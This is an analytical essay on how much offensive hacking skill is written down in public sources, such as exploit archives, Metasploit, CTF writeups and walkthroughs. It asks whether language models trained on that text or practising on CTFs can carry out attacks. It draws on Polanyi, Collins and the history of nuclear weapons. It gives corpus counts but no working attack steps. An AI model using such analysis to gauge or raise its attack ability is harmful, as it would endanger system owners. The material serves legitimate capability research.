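# How much offensive security know-how is already written down in public text

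## Tacit knowledge, public text and how models learn from it

Offensive security is the practice of breaking into computer systems, usually with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Practitioners use much the same techniques as intruders, and they learn many of them from one another in public. They post working attack code, logs of the commands they typed, video demonstrations and long accounts of how they broke into practice machines. Anyone with a browser can read step-by-step accounts of thousands of break-ins. What would such a reader still have to learn before carrying one out?

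How much offensive security know-how is in public text matters more now that companies train large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, on huge amounts of web text that include much of this material. If the text contains most of the know-how, a model trained on it should come close to a working hacker. But if essential parts are missing, the model should answer questions about attacks well and still fail to complete them. The execution gap is the difference between a model's ability to answer questions about attacks and its ability to complete them.

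### What hackers write down

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone set it up, that lets a person do what the owner did not intend. Suppose a web-shop program shows any invoice to anyone who changes the invoice number in the address bar. If many shops run that program, the flaw will probably get a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The entry names the product and describes the flaw, often in a sentence or two, but rarely explains how to exploit it.

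An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that uses a vulnerability. A proof of concept (PoC) shows that someone can trigger the flaw, for instance by making a program crash, but it often stops well short of a working attack. Getting from the crash to control of the machine can be most of the work.

Hackers also practise in capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs), where they break into purpose-built systems to find a hidden string, the flag, which proves that they got in. Many then publish a walkthrough, or writeup, which usually presents the route that worked. A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, including the failures, with each command, its output and the next decision. A one-page walkthrough may leave out hours of failed attempts, so a learner who reads only the walkthrough doesn't see how its author recognised that an approach was failing and gave it up.

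### Polanyi's bicycle

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, gave the classic reason to doubt that writing can convey a whole skill. He developed it in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and condensed it in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) to "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example is riding a bicycle. Most cyclists can ride without being able to explain how they stay upright, and some hold quite wrong beliefs about it.

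*The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives the physics of keeping a bicycle upright. A rider who tips by an angle α must steer into a curve on the side of the tilt, and the curve's radius r should be proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. At double the speed, the same tilt calls for a curve four times as wide. The rule is easy to write down, but nobody learns to ride by reading it, because a beginner has no time to estimate v and α and no practised way of turning the result into movements of the arms and hips.

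The card holds codified knowledge, which is knowledge in text, code or symbols that others can copy and use. The cyclist has tacit knowledge: what a skilled person can do but has not put, or cannot put, into words. "Has not" and "cannot" are very different conditions. A hacker who forgets to mention which version of a tool she used has left out something she could easily have added. A hacker who glances at a server's reply and feels that something is off may be unable to say what she noticed. (The sociologist Harry Collins has sorted tacit knowledge into kinds along roughly these lines, and economists have asked when writing it down is worth the cost.)

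Polanyi thought that intellectual skills had the same structure as physical ones like cycling. His example in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) is medical diagnosis. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but students can't use the lists until they have learnt to apply them at the bedside. Hackers read the output of unfamiliar systems for signs of weakness, which seems much closer to diagnosis than to cycling.

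Text is still useful for learning a skill. Polanyi also imagined a person who has never seen a car and memorizes a driving manual. Using the manual's illustrations, this person can identify the controls and try each operation at the wheel, and with practice the words are absorbed into the skill. *Personal Knowledge* similarly describes the rules of an art as maxims that are useful to someone who can integrate them into practical knowledge but cannot replace that knowledge (passage reproduced in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts*, 2020).

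Polanyi went further and held that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, because even the plainest instruction depends on someone understanding it. That may well be true, but it applies equally to a simple recipe, so it doesn't help us judge how much a particular text leaves out. The boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge can also move. Polanyi accepted that motion studies, which break a performance into its component movements, can identify some of what a skilled person does without knowing it. He thought such studies were always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the separate movements must still discover the knack of coordinating them. Only evidence can settle how large a gap remains between text and skill in hacking, and for which readers.

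### From rules to examples

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the labour economist David Autor (2014) applied Polanyi's remark about people to machines and called it Polanyi's paradox. Autor argues that conventional programming requires a programmer to understand every step of a task and then write instructions that make the computer reproduce those steps. Bookkeeping and payroll meet that condition, and computers took over much of that work. Recognising a bird from a fleeting glimpse does not, because the people who can do it cannot state the rules they follow. On this account, the programmer's ability to state the procedure limited automation, however fast the computer was.

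Autor saw engineers getting past the limit in two ways. One was to simplify the surroundings until rules were enough. Robots fit windscreens on an assembly line, where every car arrives in the same position, but repair firms still send a technician to replace a broken one. The other was machine learning, in which a program learns a pattern from examples without anyone writing rules for it. In Autor's example, a rule that a chair must have legs, arms, a seat and a back excludes many chairs, and a looser rule includes tables. A learning program instead uses a large set of labelled pictures to work out which features make an object more likely to be a chair.

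In 2014 Autor considered the results of machine learning uneven. He reported that some computer scientists expected more data and computing power to bring the programs up to human ability or beyond it, while others suspected that the programs would do well on average but miss the most informative exceptions. Later progress has supported the first view on many of the tasks Autor listed as hard, including writing a persuasive paragraph. The worry about exceptions still has some force in security, where the flaw is often a case the designers did not foresee.

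Somebody once had to state a rule for a machine to use it, but now that models learn from examples, a record of somebody following the rule may be enough. People can learn this way too. Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* quotes Polanyi's observation that an apprentice learns by watching and imitating a master, and so absorbs even rules that the master could not state. A trajectory comes closer to watching the master work than a walkthrough does, because a walkthrough is mostly the master's explanation.

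*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared expert mathematics tutors' own account of how they respond to a pupil's mistake with one that a model wrote after reading tutoring conversations. The tutors' account had three steps, which earlier researchers had distilled from interviews with four experts. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was given 320 conversations with both novice and expert replies and asked to write out the steps that the experts were following. Novices given the model's steps then wrote replies about half a point closer to the experts', on a ten-point scale, than novices given the tutors' own account. When the model wrote its steps without seeing the conversations, they worked no better than the tutors' account.

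So the model needed the recordings to recover something the experts had shown but had not managed to say. The result is limited, because GPT-4o also did the scoring, and among the novices the clear advantage was in how caring the replies sounded, with no significant difference in how useful they were. Tutoring by chat is also a favourable case, because the performance consists of words and the transcript captures nearly all of it. Hacking shares part of that advantage, since a command log records nearly everything a hacker did, though it can omit much of what the hacker considered, suspected and ruled out between commands.

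Some researchers try to fill in that missing thought. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) treats web text as a compressed record of the thinking behind it. It assumes that a person first has an unwritten thought Z and then writes the text X, so p(Z, X) = p(Z) p(X | Z). Ordinary training fits only p(X), the probability of the text. The proposed method trains a model to infer a plausible Z from X and then to learn from both. This should work best for steps that most competent readers would fill in the same way. The model has much less evidence when the missing piece was specific to one occasion, such as a setting that the author changed on the practice machine and forgot to mention. Machine learning therefore reduces Polanyi's obstacle but doesn't remove it, because a model can infer an unstated pattern only from traces that somebody recorded.

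Scholars disagree about whether picking up such patterns gives a model tacit knowledge of its own. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) contrasts Budding, who argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, with Collins and Thorne, who argue that the models cannot yet acquire the collective knowledge of small expert groups.

### How a model learns

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. Mid-training continues on smaller, selected data. The term is recent and loosely defined. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses it for an intermediate stage that mixes specialised material, such as code or mathematics, with general text. Post-training then adapts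 the model to particular tasks. Its two main methods, according to *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025), are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives a reward for success.

Models can learn hacking skills in a different way at each stage of training. During pretraining, a model gets better at predicting the next line of a command log if it learns the patterns that link what the screen showed to what the hacker typed next. Mid-training can give a specialised subject far more weight than it has on the web. Liu and colleagues made code 20% of the mid-training mix for a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. After fine-tuning, the model's prediction error on a set of Python programs was 1.888, compared with 2.174 for a model that had continued training on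 ordinary web text. Mixes of mathematics, instructions or general knowledge produced almost no improvement on the same programs. The model is very small by current standards, but the result suggests that how closely the material matches the task matters, as well as how much of it there is.

Reinforcement learning depends least on what people have written. A CTF suits it well because the flag is an automatic and unambiguous sign of success. The model can keep trying after it fails, and each attempt produces a new trajectory that no one had to publish. Polanyi's pupil had to work out for himself what the instructions left out, and this kind of practice gives a model some chance to do the same.

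### Why knowing and doing come apart

Missing tacit knowledge is only one possible cause of an execution gap. Another is that a break-in requires many steps in sequence, while exam questions test one thing at a time and multiple-choice exams even include the right answer among the options. Autor mentions an economic model of such work, the O-ring production function, in which the failure of any one step ruins the whole product. If an attack takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the attack only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), even if the text it learned from left nothing out. In practice a model can often notice an error and retry, which improves the odds.

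Developers also train many models to refuse requests for help with attacks, and a model without a good way to run commands and see their results will fail whatever text it was trained on. The size of the gap is therefore poor evidence, on its own, of how much the public text leaves out. A gap that closes also does not prove that the text was complete, since practice, better tools or greater reliability over long tasks may have closed it.

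### Four meanings of "written down"

The claim that hacking is all written down runs together four questions:

- Does the text exist?
- Is it complete?
- Does a reader who follows it succeed?
- Does a model absorb it in usable form?

The answers can differ for the same text. For example, Polanyi's rule for how cyclists keep their balance is written down and physically correct, but a beginner who relies on it will fall.

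Researchers can largely establish whether the text exists by counting CVEs, PoCs and walkthroughs and looking for them in the collections that developers use for training. A high count can still mislead, because a thousand walkthroughs may repeat the same few techniques and no public count includes what practitioners keep for clients, employers or buyers.

Whether a text is complete depends on what the reader already knows, so any judgement of completeness has to specify that knowledge. A walkthrough that tells the reader to gain administrator rights "in the usual way" is complete for a professional but nearly useless to a beginner. In Polanyi's view, no text is complete for a reader with no prior knowledge.

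A more direct test is to install the same software, follow the published steps and see whether the attack works. If it fails, the text may have left something out, the reader may have made a mistake, or the software may have changed since publication. Success can also mislead, because an expert who reproduces an attack from a thin report may have filled gaps from experience without noticing them.

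A model may learn little it can use from a passage in its training data, or it may be able to recite an exploit but fail to recognise when to use it. A model can also use a technique it never absorbed from its training data, by looking it up during the task or arriving at it through practice. To isolate the effect of reading, researchers have to add hacking text to a model's training data or remove it, keep everything else the same, and then test whether the model can carry out attacks as well as answer questions about them.

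## What theory and the history of other crafts predict

Many trained scientists have failed to reproduce a colleague's work from published instructions. Sociologists have studied laboratories that tried to build a device or repeat a measurement from papers, and these cases give some idea of what a written record of hacking might lack. Much of the missing information could have gone into the papers, but the authors either did not know it mattered or preferred to keep it to themselves.

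### Building a laser from the literature

A TEA laser is a gas laser that runs at normal atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure earlier designs could reach. A Canadian defence laboratory got one working in 1968, kept it secret for two years and announced it early in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler of the two main versions could build another in a few days.

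Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the skill of building a TEA laser spread to Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed members of each, and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them. He chose the laser partly because anyone could tell whether a laboratory had succeeded. Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with preprints and internal reports. The British laboratories learned from others that were further ahead, through visits, telephone calls or a scientist who moved between them.

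Scientists left out some of the missing detail on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles always proved the work had been done but never gave enough detail for anyone else to do it. Scientists usually answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, which one described as telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Visitors therefore learned only what they knew to ask about.

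Other details were missing because nobody had noticed them. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a large capacitor that feeds the laser's top electrode. The circuit diagram shows the wire between them but not its length. A builder with only the diagram puts the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the long wire then has too much inductance (resistance to a sudden change in current) for the laser to work. A builder who has visited a working laser copies the metal frame that holds the capacitor close to the electrode, perhaps without knowing why it is there.

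Instructions could also specify more precision than was needed. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that believed this could not make the electrodes. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought a conversation between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

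Even the experts did not fully understand the laser, so no author could have fully explained it in writing. One builder had four contradictory theories of how it worked, and one British group gave up after its apparently exact copy of a working laser did nothing. Such gaps in knowledge can last a long time. Collins (2001) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals, and he attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

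The laser study covers a handful of laboratories and a literature that was barely a year old when Collins began. The early articles were mostly claims of priority. A later one included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American laboratory set out to build a laser from it. The laboratory first phoned the authors to check the tolerances, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not yet know whether the laser had worked. His study is strong evidence that the early papers were inadequate for building a laser, but it can't show that a more detailed paper would also have been inadequate.

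### Which gaps a better text could fill

Collins later decided that his early writing on tacit knowledge had mixed up different things. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book on the subject, divides it into three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is unwritten for no deep reason. Someone is keeping a secret, or an expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear.
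- Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, as balancing on a bicycle does. Science could in principle describe it, but a person would still struggle to use the description.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and a person picks it up by living among its members. Collins sees no way, from what we know now, to make it explicit.

He adds that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational knowledge, meaning knowledge that could have been recorded. A sentence about the length of a wire would have solved the capacitor problem, and a photograph of a banister rail would have solved the problem with the electrodes.

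Relational gaps, such as a forgotten setting, are probably common in hacking too. But a model learns from many accounts, and different authors forget different things. Suppose each account of a technique has a 90% chance of leaving out a particular detail, independently of the others. The chance that 50 accounts all leave it out is then about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). More accounts help much less when the omissions have a common cause. If every author thinks a detail is too obvious to mention, or every professional has a reason to hide it, 50 accounts are no more likely to include it than one.

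Somatic knowledge matters less. A few jobs need steady hands, such as soldering wires to a chip or picking a lock, but most hacking happens at a keyboard and can usually wait while the hacker looks something up. Collins makes a similar point about cycling on the Moon, where a bicycle would tip over slowly enough to give its rider more time to apply a rule like Polanyi's. The brain's contribution to somatic knowledge, such as a tester's sense that a server's reply is odd, is harder to dismiss, but a model may be able to learn it from command logs, which contain many replies together with what somebody typed next.

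Collective knowledge is the most serious obstacle. In Collins's book, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable depends on the people who eat bread. An intruder who writes a false invoice needs to know how colleagues at that company word real requests. One who has already got in needs to know what the company's administrators normally do at night to avoid standing out. Choosing where to look for flaws also takes some sense of how programmers work and which parts of a product they tend to rush.

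Language models complicate Collins's view. Ordinary language is a collective skill, and models became fluent in it largely from training on text. A large community that writes a lot evidently leaves many traces of what its members take for granted. A team of ten specialists who mostly talk to each other leaves far fewer, which may be why Collins and Thorne put the limit at the knowledge of small expert groups. Hacking has both a large public community of learners and many small private teams.

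### Copying the bomb

The design of nuclear weapons is a harder test, because states had strong reasons to succeed and some of them had excellent documents. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied it in 1995, and their chapter on nuclear weapons in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes how badly the physicists of the Manhattan Project underestimated the work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. The first plans were for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much of it came from engineering problems that had looked simple in advance, even though the physics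 had been in fairly good order from the start.

The attempts to copy the bomb are stronger evidence. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945. Soviet designers set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also began by copying and had scientists who had worked on the original, but it took longer than the Manhattan Project and ended up with a noticeably different design.

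These delays had causes other than missing know-how. Even with complete documents, the Soviet Union would have had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers among them insisted that computer programs of up to a million lines had not removed the need for human judgement. They were in a good position to know, but they also had some interest in believing they were hard to replace.

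Some evidence points the other way. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a trio who finished a design in 1967 after three years of part-time work, including computer modelling and a few controlled explosions. Nobody built the bomb, but a weapons designer at the Livermore laboratory told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

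So knowledge of the design seems to have spread more easily than the ability to make the thing. Hacking mostly lacks that division, because a finished exploit is a file, and whoever downloads it has the tool, with no machining or chemistry left to do. The remaining difficulty is closer to that of Iraq's weapons programme, which bought much of its equipment but then needed time to learn to run it. Someone who downloads an exploit similarly has to recognise where it applies and adapt it to a machine its author never saw.

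### What makes writing worth the trouble

People often leave unwritten what they could write down, and Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge don't explain why. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argued that whether people write something down depends on the costs and benefits they expect. They distinguished knowledge that people have already articulated, knowledge they could articulate but haven't, and knowledge that nobody can articulate. They set the last kind aside as "not very interesting" and concentrated on what people could write down.

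The economists also suspected that other researchers were too quick to call knowledge tacit. Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* explains their argument with the idea of a codebook, the shared reference a reader needs to understand a message. Experts may know their codebook so well that they never open it, and an observer may wrongly conclude that they rely on something unwritten. For instance, an experienced tester rarely looks up the rules by which browsers communicate with web servers, and walkthroughs seldom repeat them. Those rules are all in public standards, so a model trained on those standards has the information that the walkthroughs leave out.

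Writing down a craft for the first time takes a lot of work. *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge* (Cowan and Foray, 1997) divides that work into building a model of the activity, creating a language for it and writing the messages. The computer industry had already done nearly all of the first two parts for hackers, since commands, file formats and network protocols have exact, documented meanings. A hacker can record a step by pasting the command and doesn't have to find words for it, as a surgeon does when describing how hard to pull on a piece of tissue.

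The messages also take little effort to produce. A hacker types commands and gets mostly text back, so a program can save the whole session as it happens. Practice systems make the record more useful, because the author and the reader can start from identical machines. The laser builders didn't have that advantage, since each laboratory began with its own transformer, electrodes and bench layout. Readers can also check the results quickly, at least in competitions. CTF challenges are usually small tasks, as *Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2025) notes, so a reader can find out in an afternoon whether a walkthrough works. Authors also benefit from publishing, since a good writeup can build their reputation among other hackers and help them find a job.

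The same reasoning predicts where the written record will be sparse. Dead ends take time to describe and do little for the author's reputation, so most accounts leave them out. Deciding where to look takes more effort to explain than any command does, because there is no ready-made language for it. Targets also differ, and they change with every update. Kimble reports the economists' view that codifying knowledge brings increasing returns in a stable setting, but that in a changing one the codebook needs constant upkeep. Instructions for breaking into a popular program may be useful to thousands of readers for years, but a description of one company's network is useful to almost nobody, and only until the company rearranges it.

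Hackers have an unusually strong motive for secrecy. If a hacker publishes a method that depends on an unknown flaw, the software's maker can repair the flaw, and the method stops working on every machine that installs the repair. A better way to sort a list, by contrast, still works after it is published.

Much of what an attacker needs to know may also have nothing to do with hacking. In the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Rebecca Slayton argued that breaking into information systems is fairly cheap but using them to cause physical damage is not. Her main case is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The attackers needed to know how the plant controlled the pressure in its centrifuges, and engineers often pass on such knowledge without recording it on paper or computer. Slayton concludes that gathering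 this intelligence was the great expense, and that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran while delaying the nuclear programme by less than three months. An article in War on the Rocks makes a related point about ordinary intrusions: well-known exploits can be highly effective for an attacker who knows the target better than its defenders expect. Walkthroughs are unlikely to contain such knowledge, but an attacker can collect some of it during the attack.

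*Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, a direct reply to Cowan and colleagues, argues that their economic account overlooks the difference between knowing facts and having a skill, and that people can rarely codify a body of knowledge completely without losing part of it. Kimble adds the example of the copier company Xerox, which tried to record how it thought its staff should work and ignored practical knowledge that later proved vital. The objection is fair, and it applies to hacking, where a manual of approved testing methods may have little in common with what a good tester does on a difficult day. A raw command log is less open to this objection because it records what the tester actually did. Cowan and colleagues set aside knowledge that cannot be put into words, so their account cannot show how much of any craft consists of it. The account is more useful for predicting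 what the written record covers, which should be a lot about practice machines and old flaws and little about long operations against real organisations.

### Hacking beside other crafts

The table compares the conditions that make a craft easier or harder to learn from a written record. Its entries are broad judgements, and each craft has exceptions.

| Craft | Bodily skill | Medium of work | Cost of practice | Speed of feedback | Incentive to publish |
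|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Little, except with hardware | Commands, code and text; sometimes people | Low on copied machines, high for realistic networks | Seconds for a command; slow or absent on whether anyone noticed | Strong for solved challenges, weak for methods still in use |
| Ordinary programming | Little | Code and text | Very low | Seconds for a test, months for a poor design | Strong for shared code, weak for a firm's own product |
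| Building a TEA laser | Moderate | Metal, gas and high voltage | Hundreds of pounds or more, and days or weeks per machine | Quick once built, but the cause of a failure is obscure | Strong for claiming a result, weak for explaining it fully |
| Nuclear weapons design | Little for designers, more for those who build | Calculations, explosives and fissile metal | Enormous | Slow, and full tests are rare or absent | Very weak |
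| Laboratory biology | Considerable | Cells, chemicals and instruments | Moderate to high | Hours to weeks, often ambiguous | Strong for findings, weaker for small details of method |
| Surgery | Very high | Living tissue | High, and mostly under supervision | Immediate for bleeding, years for some outcomes | Strong for new techniques, weak for personal mistakes |

Hacking looks much better suited to learning from text than surgery or laser building, but no better suited than programming. Hacking and programming both consist largely of typing and give quick feedback, and people can practise both on a cheap computer. The knowledge also overlaps, since understanding how a program handles its input helps a person see how it might mishandle it.

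Programming may even be better recorded than offensive security. A shared software project often keeps every version of its code, the discussion of each change and the tests the code had to pass, which together are closer to a trajectory than a walkthrough is. Programmers also usually work on systems they are allowed to inspect, with error messages meant to help them. An attacker often sees a system only from outside and has to guess at its code. A correct program also stays correct after it is published, at least until something around it changes.

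Success is easier to judge in hacking competitions than in programming. Finding the flag, a hidden string, shows that a competitor has solved the challenge, while a program can pass all its tests and still be slow, confusing or built for the wrong purpose. Real intrusions lack this advantage because they have no flag to find, and an attack that reaches its goal may still count as a failure if it alerts the defenders.

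On balance, hacking seems to be a branch of computing whose written record is somewhat patchier, rather than an exception among crafts. General computing text is therefore relevant too. Slayton points out that attackers and defenders need very similar skills, so software manuals, repair notes and advice to administrators also teach offence. If that is right, counting only exploits and walkthroughs understates what a model can learn from reading, and a model that had never seen a walkthrough would still have learned a good deal about breaking into computers.

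### Three predictions

The first possibility is that text is enough. On this view, the tacit part of hacking is mostly relational, and a model trained on a wide range of text can use another account or a technical standard to fill in what one author leaves out. Any remaining execution gap comes from unreliability over long tasks, refusals or poor tools, and should close as developers fix those problems, even if the model never practices hacking. The model should also be able to handle systems that no walkthrough covers, because it has learned the general craft as well as the published solutions.

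A failure would count against this only if those other explanations were ruled out. Suppose a model has read a great deal about hacking, has good tools and no tendency to refuse, and carries out single steps reliably. If it still fails to complete attacks, but does much better once someone tells it where to look, then it lacks judgement that its reading did not supply. It would also count against this if more hacking text kept raising a model's exam scores without raising the number of attacks it completes.

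The opposite prediction is that text leaves a lasting gap that practice on copied machines won't close either. The missing knowledge would be held collectively by small teams that write little, or be specific to one organisation and its equipment. Models would become excellent at hacking challenges and known flaws but remain well behind skilled people in long operations against unfamiliar targets. The history of the atomic bomb gives this view some support, because copying it was slow even for a determined state with a stolen design. But much of that delay came from materials and manufacturing that hacking does not need, which weakens the comparison.

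A failure by this year's models would not establish a lasting gap, since next year's may succeed. One clear success would be stronger evidence against such a gap. If models completed long attacks on realistic systems they had never seen, about as often as experts and without an expert guiding them, then the missing knowledge was either inessential or within reach. The systems would have to belong to active organisations with people defending them, or be good imitations, because an idle practice machine leaves out most of the collective knowledge in dispute.

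A third view is that practice with automatic feedback makes the written record less important. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if nuclear weapons designers died without passing on their tacit knowledge, others could recover it only by a process much like the original invention. That would take bomb designers years, but a model can fail thousands of times on a copy of a practice machine at little cost, so rediscovering what writers left out may be cheaper than persuading them to write it down. Text would still help the model get started, because a learner that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. After that, the supply of good practice systems would matter more than the supply of walkthroughs.

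Early results don't yet show whether practice teaches models more than reading does. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero both improved models' scores on hacking tests. CTF-Dojo provides a large set of running challenges with clear feedback, while Cyber-Zero makes training material from public writeups without running any challenges. Cyber-Zero's success suggests that writeups contain more usable skill than we would expect if hacking skill came almost entirely from practice.

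A better test would give the same amount of practice to two models, only one of which was pretrained on hacking text. If the model without the text stayed far behind however long both practised, the written record would not be secondary to practice. The case for practice would also be weakened if its gains disappeared on systems unlike the training challenges, or on tasks where no program could check for success. Realistic practice is expensive. The article in War on the Rocks counts a cyber range, a network built for training and testing, among the great costs of developing an offensive capability.

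## Counts of public hacking material and its place in training data

Few public documents contain a full trajectory, which would include the hacker's goal, reasoning, commands, output and failures. The table shows what each genre usually includes, though careful authors often include more.

| Genre | Goal | Reasoning | Commands or code | Output | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoC in an exploit archive | Yes | Little | Yes | Sometimes | No |
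| Module in an attack toolkit | Yes | Little, in comments | Yes, as a program | No | No |
| CTF writeup | Usually | Often | Yes | Often | Occasionally |
| Practice-machine walkthrough | Yes | Usually | Yes | Usually | Occasionally |
| Disclosed bug bounty report | Yes | Some | Usually | Often, as screenshots | Rarely |
| Technique reference | Yes | In general terms | Short examples | Rarely | No |
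| Terminal recording or command log | Often missing | No | Yes | Yes in a recording, no in a bare list of commands | Yes, unless edited |
| Video demonstration | Yes | If the author speaks | On screen | On screen | Sometimes |

Commands are the best-preserved part of an attempt. Reasoning varies a great deal from author to author, and most of the failures are gone.

### Exploit archives and toolkits

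Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, gathered 470,921 proof-of-concept (PoC) reports from 13 archives as they stood in July 2024. More than half came from the bug trackers of the software company Red Hat (176,105) and the programming language PHP (80,477). Users report all kinds of faults on bug trackers, including crashes that are no use to an intruder. Only 18.5% of all the reports carry a CVE number. A report without one can still describe a real attack, because some authors forget to add the number or publish before it exists, but the total probably includes many ordinary faults.

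Four archives are closer to what most people would call an exploit collection. Packet Storm had 52,109 reports, Exploit Database 45,784, Seebug 44,232 and CXSecurity 40,385, for a total of about 182,500, with some exploits counted more than once. Exploit Intel's *Exploit Database*, a tracker that draws on many sources, listed 147,048 exploits in 2026, though it labels some of them as writeups. Its total counts an exploit for a sample project the same as one for Windows. Two entries near the top of its list concern an online food-ordering system and a pharmacy program from SourceCodester, a site that gives away sample projects.

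Metasploit, a free toolkit that testers use to run attacks, is much smaller. Its own list, recent enough to include a flaw from 2026, has 6,168 modules, including 2,629 exploits, 1,706 payloads (the code an exploit delivers once it has worked) and 1,327 auxiliary tools such as scanners. Rapid7's *Metasploit 2025 Annual Wrap-Up* reports 139 new modules and 66 contributors for that year. Some of the recent growth in exploits came from a volunteer moving more than 30 existing modules for keeping access to a machine into the exploit category.

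Metasploit modules are among the most codified forms of hacking knowledge, since the user picks a few settings and the program carries out the attack. One module from 2025 exploits a weakness in how Windows networks issue digital certificates. According to Rapid7, the same attack usually takes several manual, error-prone steps with other tools. The module's source code shows how the attack works, while a log of a tester using it would show very little of this. A model trained on the code can therefore learn details that the module's users never need to know.

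### Walkthroughs

Capture-the-flag (CTF) players post their writeups, or links to them, on CTFtime, a site that lists competitions and teams. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 10,000 writeups from the site but kept only 1,084. They required at least 30 lines of text and a description of the challenge, and they rejected writeups with images or outside links. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) were less strict, used a model to fill in missing descriptions, and kept 6,188.

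By the stricter standard, only about one writeup in ten is complete as plain text. The rest still have some value, but their text is missing a screenshot, a linked script or a statement of the problem.

Gaps in one writeup matter less if other people describe the same challenge. CTFtime's index, for example, lists writeups by two different teams of a challenge called "message-board". But the 6,188 writeups that Zhuo and colleagues kept cover 4,610 challenges, an average of 1.3 each, so at least about two-thirds of those challenges have only one writeup. Techniques that recur in many challenges are therefore much better covered than tricks that only one challenge needed.

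Practice-machine walkthroughs tend to be longer. *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) describes a security model and reports the sizes of its training texts, which include 596 walkthroughs from the blog of one prolific author, 0xdf. These average 18,472 tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads text. That is about 14,000 words at a rough three-quarters of a word per token, though the real count may be lower because terminal output breaks into more fragments than ordinary prose.

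The team added tutorials and reference pages from three other sites, which brought the offensive part of the collection to 4,032 documents and 37.8 million tokens. By the same rough conversion, that is 28 million words, or nearly 300 long books. All of it came from four websites, so the total amount of public material must be considerably larger.

The same collection includes 9,674 internet standards totaling 203 million tokens, more than five times as many as the offensive material, so it also provides plenty of training text on the rules that walkthroughs rely on without explaining.

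Writeups often outlast the systems they describe, because organisers rarely keep a challenge running for long after the competition. *CTF Archive* (2025) describes a project that has restored more than 650 old challenges to working order. People can check writeups against the restored challenges, and a model can practise on them and produce new logs.

### Reference works and bounty reports

Reference works describe techniques without following any one attempt from start to finish. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real intruders have used, contributed 1,655 pages to the RedSage collection, averaging 4,806 tokens each. It covers intruders' goals well, along with which groups have used which method. Suryanto and colleagues generated exam questions from their reference material, including one on how malware called SHOTPUT obscures its files. The answer is XOR encoding, a simple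 way of scrambling data. A model can answer correctly without being able to scramble data itself.

Entries in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's annotated version of the CVE list, are much shorter. The 194,134 entries in the collection average 310 tokens.

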